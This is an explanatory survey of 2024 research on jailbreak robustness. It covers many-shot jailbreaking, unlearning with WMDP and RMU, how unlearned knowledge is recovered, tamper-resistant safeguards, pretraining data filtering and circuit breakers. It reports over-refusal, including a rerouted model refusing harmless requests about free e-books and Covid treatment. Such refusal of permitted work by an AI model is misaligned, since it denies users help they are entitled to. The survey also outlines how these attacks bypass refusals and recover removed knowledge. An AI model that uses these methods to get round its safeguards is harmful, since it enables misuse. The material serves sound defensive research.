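# Unlearning, circuit breakers and adversarial robustness on the Alignment Forum in 2024

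## Jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. In 2024 researchers proposed several defences intended to do more than teach a model to refuse. Some were meant to delete dangerous knowledge from the model, and others to interrupt its internal computation as soon as a harmful answer began to form. People disagreed about whether these defences would last, and much of the debate took place on two connected websites, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

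The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a place for researchers to discuss how to keep very powerful AI systems in line with human values. It is run by the team behind LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, the two sites share a database. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. In 2021 only about 50 to 100 people could post to the Alignment Forum without review, so posts there have usually passed a filter that ordinary LessWrong posts have not. Most of the defences came from papers written elsewhere, and people on the forums tested them and argued at length about what the tests meant.

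### Refusals and attackers

Refusal training comes after a language model has learned to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. It is a kind of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers train the model on conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and the training strengthens those that score well. Markers in the text separate the user's words from the assistant's. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a model learns from this format that the user's side may contain anything, while the assistant's side follows the rules. If developers push the training too far, the model over-refuses, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

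Refusal training changes how the model responds to a plain request, but doesn't necessarily change what it is able to write. The model processes text through many layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. After refusal training, the activations for a harmful request lead to a refusal, but they can still contain the information needed to answer. This is one reason some researchers turned to unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself.

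How much the leftover material matters depends on the attacker. Researchers call a statement of what the attacker can do a threat model, and three of them matter here:

- The attacker can only send prompts, through a chat page or a programming interface (API). The company keeps the model on its own machines and can inspect or alter everything that goes in or comes out.
- The attacker can fine-tune through the provider. The customer uploads examples, and the company runs the training and keeps the resulting model.
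- The attacker holds the weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that make up the model. Such a person can retrain the model, edit its activations in the middle of a computation, or leave out any filter the developer built around it.

Ackerman and Panickssery warn that people can undo any safety fine-tuning on a model with open weights. A prompt filter may stop someone who can only send prompts to the model, but anyone with a private copy can bypass the filter.

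### Many-shot jailbreaking

In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study by Anil, Durmus and colleagues of an attack that needs only prompts. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. This had become practical because models' context windows, which limit how much text they can take in at once, had grown. According to Anthropic's accompanying blog post, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the context window was about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at the start of 2023 and a million or more for some models by the time of the study.

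With five examples in the prompt, the attack on Claude 2.0 never worked on the tasks the team tried, but with 256 it worked consistently. The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about malign personality traits, and around 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all four models. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing.

Many-shot jailbreaking appears to exploit in-context learning, an ability users value, in which a model learns from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, after a few pairs of English and French words, a model will translate the next English word into French. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking followed the same kind of curve as in-context learning on harmless tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions. If the same mechanism underlies both, developers cannot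 simply disable it, because users would lose the useful ability too.

The curve is a power law. The team measured the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, a number that is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it fell roughly as

−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−a)

where n is the number of examples in the prompt. C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is to begin with, and the exponent a sets how quickly further examples wear that down. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relation is a straight line, with C as its height and a as its steepness. (The full formula adds a constant K, a floor that the curve approaches and never crosses. If K is well above zero, no number of examples makes the harmful answer likely.) Larger models tended to have larger exponents, so the attack often needed fewer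 examples on the more capable model.

A lasting defence would have to bring a close to zero, or raise K. The team tried ordinary refusal training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning. It also trained the model against this specific attack, using harmless replies to attack prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to thirty. Every version raised C, but none changed a much, and the team saw no significant change in K during training. Oddly, after enough supervised training, harmless examples in the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, apparently because the model had already learned to give such answers, but harmful examples kept almost all of their effect.

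Raising C delays the failure but doesn't prevent it, as an example with invented numbers shows. For a yes/no question with a = 0.5 and C = 8, the negative log-probability at 64 examples is 8/√64 = 1, which is a probability of about 37%. If fine-tuning doubles C to 16, the negative log-probability at 64 examples rises to 2 and the probability drops to about 14%. But at 256 examples the negative log-probability is 16/√256 = 1, and the probability returns to about 37%. Doubling C only means that the attacker needs four times as many examples.

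Multiplying C by some factor multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by that factor raised to the power 1/a. With a = 1, doubling C would only double the number of examples, so raising C would protect larger models less if they have larger exponents. Context windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to a million, a factor of 250. With a = 0.5, a developer would have to raise C almost sixteenfold just to offset that growth.

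Anil and colleagues say that delaying the jailbreak might be enough for a model with a fixed, limited context window. They doubt that it is a long-term solution, partly because combining the attack with other jailbreaks could lower C again and undo the delay. Anthropic wrote that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak."

The team had more success changing the prompt than changing the model. In one test, on requests involving deception and with 205 examples in the prompt, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) was 61%. Adding demonstrations of refusals before the prompt lowered it only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. That is a large effect for a simple measure, but the figures cover only one category of request, and the team left for later the question of how much the warning harms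 ordinary use. The measure also requires a company to control the prompt, since someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the warning out.

The study led a commenter on LessWrong to worry about models offered only through an API. People can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, which makes its guardrails useless for safety. If a long enough prompt has the same effect, companies that only sell API access may have a similar problem, more so than with ordinary jailbreaks. The commenter thought a company might still be able to reliably detect such prompts, or their effect on the model, even if the model could not resist them. If the analogy holds, longer context windows reduce the difference between what an attacker can do by prompting a model and by retraining it.

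### Attempts to flatten the slope

Why would training move C and leave a alone? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offered an account based on Bayes' rule. On this account a model behaves as if it were working out what kind of text it is reading. It starts with a prior probability for each kind, and every example in the prompt counts as evidence. In terms of log-odds,

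log-odds after n examples = prior log-odds + evidence from the n examples

Refusal training could lower the model's prior for harmful behaviour, or it could weaken the effect of the evidence by changing what the model has learned about harmful text. Arora and colleagues fitted a formula with separate parameters for each to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, before and after its instruction tuning. The tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still overwhelmed it. In small models trained from scratch on artificial data, light fine-tuning likewise shifted the prior and left the other parameters mostly unchanged, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppression held. The team does not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, since other formulas fitted the curves about as well.

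In December 2024, the pessimistic reading appeared in an Alignment Forum comment on the linkpost for *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a paper about a different attack. The commenter had just visited the many-shot poster at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and heard there that defences only shift the curve without changing the exponent. They asked whether any defence changed the exponent for the Best-of-N attack.

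Four months later, Ackerman and Panickssery reported a defense against many-shot jailbreaking. (Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study.) They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attack prompts ending with the assistant recovering and behaving properly. In half of the attack prompts, the invented dialogue used made-up speaker markers instead of the model's real ones. This prepared the model for their other measure, input sanitization, in which the company running the model strips the real markers from user input.

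The results were strong within the tested range. Two other language models judged the replies to attacks with 48 examples. The share they judged appropriate rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions, and from 3 or 4% to at least 97% on a test in which the attack tries to make the model insult the user. Fine-tuning flattened the slope on all four test sets and removed the downward trend on three. Over-refusal fell, and the model could still learn a new task from examples in the prompt. However, the judges preferred the original model's style in long harmless conversations.

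Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to the made-up labels, since without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length seems at least as important. The Anthropic team trained on short attacks and tested on longer ones, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts as long as any they tested, so their flat lines cover only lengths within the training range. Their context window was also small, at 8,192 tokens. On the one test set where a downward slope survived, they projected that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that context length was the main factor in whether attacks worked, and that well-aligned models became less consistent about safety as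 it increased. Ackerman and Panickssery's 2025 result therefore shows that fine-tuning can change the slope, which the Anthropic team had not managed in 2024, but it leaves open whether the change survives in the long context windows that made the attack a concern.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. The steering was either too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted the model's normal processing of the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) may explain why. It found that steering acts like a change in the prior, adding a constant to the log-odds, while each further example in the prompt adds evidence. Fixed steering would then delay the failure, as raising C does, and a longer prompt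 would need stronger steering.

The formula closely predicted Llama 3.1 8B's answers on held-out data (a correlation of 0.98), as well as the point at which its behaviour flips. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, so the model's answers change slowly at first and then quickly within a narrow range of prompt lengths. A tester who finds almost no harmful answers at one length therefore learns little about a prompt twice as long. The main experiments used yes/no questions about personality, so the formula may not hold for detailed instructions for something dangerous.

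Another line of work lets reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning done by two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker's examples pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, as before, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate approached zero as the amount of reasoning grew, without any training against the attack.

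The results were less clear for requests involving real misuse. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on reworded ones, where extra reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, because even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. That may well be right, but an attacker can choose ambiguous requests. The team also found that an attacker can try to make the model reason less, although a company can watch for suspiciously short reasoning.

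*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added the most robustness to models that were already robust, across several models and kinds of attack, including attacks on images. Less robust models benefited when the attack was weak enough to keep the input closer to what they had seen in training.

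## Unlearning hazardous knowledge with WMDP and RMU

In December 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper argued on the Alignment Forum that an AI system in a high-stakes setting should know only what its job requires. Jailbreaks and small amounts of fine-tuning can both bring back abilities that developers have tried to train away. Casper thought this was because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and leaves in place the abilities it learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text. A jailbreak could not bring out knowledge that the model had never had or had really lost.

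Casper also listed what a good unlearning method would have to achieve, using bioterrorism as the example. The model should fail a test on making new pathogens, even if the questions are in a rarely used language or inside a jailbreak. It should still fail after a little fine-tuning on relevant text, or with related papers in the prompt, but it should pass a high-school biology exam. There was no standard test for all this, and a commenter suggested using fictional knowledge, such as the world of Harry Potter, because it is harmless and easy to separate from other knowledge. Casper replied that the easy separation might be a drawback, because useful unlearning would probably involve fields like biotechnology, and a test should reveal whether the model had also lost its maths and physics.

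### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of knowledge in real hazardous fields. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first release had 4,157 four-choice questions and the final version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test cost more than $200,000 to develop.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components instead. For example, a cyberweapon has several components, and a model that knows nothing about one of them is less useful for building the whole. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that were sensitive. It kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test set. Models scored about the same on these as on the public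 questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

Guessing gives a score of 25%. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a score somewhat above 25% may not show knowledge. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can fail to pick the right letter while the answer is still in its weights. Much of the later argument was about this possibility.

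### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the WMDP test together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations become useless on hazardous text and stay roughly the same on other text. The hazardous text consists of biology papers that the test questions were based on and passages about hacking from GitHub. The other text comes from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the test questions. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because it was unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

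The first step is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer, such as layer 7 in the smallest model the team used. The next is to draw a random vector u, a list of numbers as long as that layer's activations, and scale it to length 1. Multiplying u by a constant c gives a target, which stays fixed throughout training. On hazardous text, the training penalises the distance between the layer's activations and this target:

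L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

Here M_updated(t) is the layer's activations at token t in the model being trained, and the double bars with the square mean squared distance. On harmless text, the training penalises any distance from the frozen copy:

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Training reduces a weighted sum of the two,

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

where α sets how much the harmless text counts (between 350 and 1,600, depending on the model). Only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

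An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. The team then found that the direction made no difference, which is why a random target works. The method's effect came from the size of the activations, since later layers have trouble processing very large activations from an early layer.

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open-weight models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge how well a model holds a conversation.

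| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

WMDP scores fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, while MMLU scores dropped by only one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of them on biology only lowered the score to 43.8%, and its MT-Bench score fell sharply to 1.43.

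RMU's collateral damage was mostly in subjects closely related to the knowledge it was meant to remove. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Its college biology score fell only five points, so a model like this might still pass Casper's biology exam, though it would be no use to a virology student.

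The team also checked whether the knowledge was still in the model. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answer off the activations, did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500, though the team tried this on just two prompts. However, fine-tuning on the hacking text brought the cyber score back.

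Li and colleagues reported this failure but placed it outside their threat model, in which the attacker fine-tunes through the provider. The provider can apply RMU after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses it. This doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights.

### Noise over the knowledge

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a short research note posted on LessWrong in July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai examined how RMU had changed Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the model added a large, meaningless vector to its activations at the layer RMU had targeted. This noise passed through every later layer and turned the output into gibberish. When they removed the noise, the model wrote coherent sentences again and recovered about 71% of its lost biology score and 45% of its lost cyber score.

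These percentages measure how much of the score lost in unlearning comes back when the noise is removed. For example, if a model scores 65 before unlearning, 30 afterwards, and 55 once the noise is removed, it has regained 25 of the 35 points it lost, or about 71%. It still scores 10 points lower than it did originally.

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow part and a deeper part. They guessed that the deeper part comes from neurons that used to handle hazardous topics and now produce noise instead of their old contribution. Their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive.

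One of the WMDP authors welcomed the note in the comments and explained that the paper had examined only probes and automated jailbreaks because it had mostly considered fine-tuning through a provider. The author was no longer sure that RMU should count as unlearning rather than a robust kind of refusal, and thought that "circuit breaking", the name of a newer method that extended RMU to other harms, might describe RMU better too.

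In reply, one of the note's co-authors compared refusal to a classifier placed in front of the model. A jailbreak that fools the classifier gives access to the intact ability, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking are supposed to damage the ability itself. By this standard, RMU seems to fall between the two. The model still detects hazardous topics, much as it would to refuse, and in biology most of the lost score returns once the model stops disrupting its own processing.

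### Hidden or removed?

Taking away the noise is only one way of looking for leftover knowledge, so it can't settle how much is left. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a more general test, based on a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has really lost this fact, its weights should look just as they would if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

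I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the test approximates it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clues about each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
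3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining cannot teach the model the held-out facts, because they cannot be inferred from the facts used for retraining. If the model answers questions about them correctly after retraining, the answers must already have been in the weights, and retraining only stopped the model from hiding them.

Deeb and Roger applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, using RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that trains the model to predict the target facts badly and one that trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from dates in the twentieth century, MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For all three methods, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Making RMU so strong that it ruined the model's other knowledge didn't do much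 to prevent this recovery, at least on the dates.

The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it can't be compared with the 71% above. In the earlier example, a model whose accuracy falls from 65% to 30% and then rises to 55% has recovered 71% of the accuracy it lost, but its final accuracy is 85% of the original (55/65). Guessing would give 38% by the same measure (25/65), so 88% is far too high to come from guessing.

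A fourth dataset consisted of invented people and their birth years, which the team taught to the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered these facts too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the team found that some people appeared twice with different birthdays and corrected the dataset. The recovery rate then stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, which had apparently removed most of the information. Facts learned in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining, and tests that use invented facts may make unlearning look better than it is. This was only one dataset, though, and the results on pretrained knowledge did not change.

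In a post on the Alignment Forum, Roger argued that researchers should aim to actually remove information from a model, because a new jailbreak could still extract information that the model only hides. Roger thought that removing certain knowledge could both limit misuse by people and make it harder for a badly misaligned AI to take over. The second benefit would not hold for a radically superintelligent system, which could work out much of the missing knowledge by itself.

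Roger suggested three ways to truly remove knowledge: teaching the model false facts so that it can't tell which are true, reversing the process by which it memorised particular documents, and filtering the pretraining data. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require true removal, since making information hard enough to reach might be enough. Their test also cannot prove removal, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass it.

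### Can the tests be trusted?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evidence against unlearning is unreliable, because an attack meant to uncover hidden knowledge can supply that knowledge itself. One earlier attack on RMU used an optimised prompt of 100 tokens and reached about 55% on the WMDP biology questions. A prompt of that length can carry roughly 1,500 bits of information, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers need only about 1,430. In an experiment, they optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, and the prompt raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

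The answer format also affects the result. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out, so the two formats suggest opposite conclusions about whether the knowledge survived.

The objection is weaker against some results than others. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on five harmless examples raised an RMU model's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Feng and colleagues also found that retraining on some facts can raise scores on others even when the facts concern different invented people, apparently because the questions share patterns. Deeb and Roger checked for such leakage in their birthday dataset, where a model that had never seen the facts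 scored at most 31%.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked, because it does not measure what the model writes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still described evaluations as relying on proxy measures that do not verify that knowledge was removed.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

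If unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights, a developer could try to stop attackers from recovering it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024), whose authors include several people from the WMDP team, introduces TAR, a method that trains the model against simulated attacks. TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard. Each round simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model stays as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. A second loss term preserves ordinary abilities, as in RMU. Maximising the attacker's error instead had not worked, because the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack.

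Across 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B, the biology score of a model treated with RMU rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9%, not far below the untreated model's 70.5%. With TAR, the score rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. But TAR lowered the general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment, a much larger drop than RMU's. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the protection was uneven against learning rates not used in TAR's training and against attacks that train a small add-on instead of all the weights.

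O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons, citing later work in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. A commenter under Roger's post considered robust protection hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources. The commenter added that if such protection did work, a model could hide hazardous facts behind a password and still pass a test based on retraining.

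TAR's threat model covers only fine-tuning. Preventing an attacker from teaching a model harmful information achieves little if the model still contains that information, because simpler attacks can extract it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known attacks that require no fine-tuning, and attack success rates on safeguarded open-weight models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

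Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, looked for signs of real deletion in a model's weights. They used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted examples for comparison. After unlearning, accuracy on those examples was around 50%, and fine-tuning on only the other images raised it to nearly 100%. The classifier retrained from scratch stayed at 50%. The team could predict how well a model resisted this recovery from measures of how far unlearning had moved its weights from the original, and they used this to design more resistant methods. The result fits Casper's view of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper, but the experiments did not include language models.

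### Leaving the knowledge out

The remaining option is never to teach the model the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had doubted that this would be enough, because an attacker can put the information back by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard it is to do so. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about the hazardous biology that WMDP covers. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small language model then reviewed some of them to keep more of the harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

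The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Models with circuit breakers quickly lost their protection even when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. To keep lucky guesses out of the results, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a separate test had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

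O'Brien and colleagues also tried Roger's idea of using false facts, mixing deliberately wrong biology documents into the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents made them better at spotting patterns in the questions.

Ten thousand training steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training text would be harder. Building WMDP and its datasets was expensive, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

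Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, filtered models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This may matter less than it appears, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model.

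A more basic limit is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, while a willingness to be rude or to comply with a harmful request does not depend on particular facts.

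## Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence against harmful output of any kind, including output that takes no special knowledge to write, such as a threatening letter. Most of them were at the company Gray Swan AI, and several had also worked on WMDP.

The idea behind circuit breakers was that people can ask for something harmful in endless ways, but the activations that produce the answer should be much the same each time. A defence that acts on those activations would not have to be designed for a particular attack. A long answer also takes many steps to generate, and the defence can interrupt it at any of them.

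### Representation rerouting

The main version of circuit breakers, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful. For Llama-3-8B, the team added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

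When a model already refuses well, a harmful request mostly produces the activations that lead to a refusal. The team instead wanted the activations that occur once a jailbreak has worked, so it deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer.

Training starts from a frozen copy of the original model, as in RMU. On harmful text, the loss is

L_harm = ReLU(cos(M_new(x), M_frozen(x)))

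where M_new(x) and M_frozen(x) are the two models' activations on the same text x. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so training pushes the new activations away from the old ones until they are perpendicular, and then stops pushing. (RMU's loss, with its fixed random target, failed to converge when the team tried it here.) On harmless text, the loss L_retain is the distance between the two models' activations, much as in RMU.

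The total loss changes during training. At step t out of T it is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_retain

The two models start out identical, so the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. Nearly all the weight is on L_harm at first, then shifts until the two losses are weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B, with α = 10, the weight on L_harm falls from about 10 to 5, and the weight on the other loss rises from about 0 to 5.

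If training works, a harmful answer pushes the model's activations into a state the later layers can't use, and the text turns into gibberish or a refusal. The method also needs little compute. Training a small add-on to the weights for 150 steps took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Zou and colleagues tested the method with nine kinds of attack, plus plain harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate over all ten tests and the rate for whichever attack worked best. R2D2 is an older defence that trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training).

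| Model | MT-Bench | Average attack success (%) | Most successful attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.60 | 76.7 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B with R2D2 | 6.00 | 31.7 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-7B with rerouting | 7.53 | 9.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.05 | 38.1 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 8.00 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Cygnet | 8.21 | 0.8 | 7.9 |

R2D2 trains on a single automated attack. It resisted that attack slightly better than rerouting did (the attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for rerouting), but another attack still succeeded against it more than two thirds of the time. Rerouting trained on no attacks, and its protection was much more even. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. It gave harmful answers in only one of the ten tests.

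The method also worked outside plain chat. In a model that accepts images, it cut the success rate of attacks using doctored images from 91% to 14%. In a model acting as an agent, it cut compliance from 82% to 14% when the team forced the model to begin a harmful action.

The defence still depends on which harms the training data covers. When the team trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the one used in training. Training on a broad category such as illegal activity carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The tests covered single requests but not long conversations.

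As an alternative to rerouting, Zou and colleagues left the model unchanged and used a small classifier to monitor its activations as it writes, stopping the answer if any token looks harmful. On five of the ten tests, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 32.6% without a defence, 6.8% with the better of two classifiers and 3.1% with rerouting. This comparison probably overstates how well the classifier works, since the attacks were not designed to fool it.

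### Over-refusal

Zou and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, still far below the 20.6% of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

In July 2024, a few days after Gray Swan published the models, a post on LessWrong reported a much larger cost. It used OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to sound harmful. In the comments, one of the people behind the post then ran 200 WildChat prompts as well:

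| Model | Refusals on WildChat (%) | Refusals on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two tests differ because OR-Bench collects prompts close to the line between harmless and harmful, and most WildChat prompts are far from it. The commenter read every WildChat prompt that any of the models had refused and found that few of the refusals were about danger. For instance, the Claude models declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, and the program that counted refusals sometimes included ordinary answers. So Claude's high refusal rate on WildChat is weak evidence that it mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones.

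The extra refusals from rerouting did look like that kind of mistake, though the rise from 5.5% to 9% is only seven more prompts out of 200. Asked for websites with free e-books, the original Llama-3-8B described Project Gutenberg, while the rerouted model refused. The rerouted model also refused a user who said they had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law." The commenter suspected that it was reacting to alarming words more than to the request as a whole. Another commenter thought this could only be part of the explanation, because the model also caught harmful requests that lacked such words or were in French.

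One reader thought it didn't matter if a model refuses a few oddly worded requests. The reply was that any detector catches more harmful requests if it is allowed to flag more harmless ones, so part of the improvement in robustness may come from the model refusing more readily. WildChat is a poor guide to how much more readily it refuses. Zou and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to match rerouting's refusal rate on WildChat, so even their comparison of the two methods could miss a large difference in refusal rates on prompts like OR-Bench's.

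### One break or many

The LessWrong post also presented its own attacks that got past the defence. Commenters disagreed about how much this showed, because one of the attacks was tuned and tested on a single harmful request.

One side argued that a defence against adversaries should be judged by its worst case, and that a single break is enough to show that a simple weakness exists. The person who ran the test added that finding a working opening took only four tries.

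A critic replied that a defence should be judged by how much harder it makes attacks, which can't be measured from one example. The critic would consider it a very strong result for circuit breakers if an existing attack needed four times as many runs per success and still worked only inconsistently. The critic also warned that apparent jailbreaks often fail on requests that need detailed knowledge, such as how to make a particular drug. The critic thought developers could easily train against the weakness, but the other side doubted this because the attack has a great many variants and no model had come close to resisting them all.

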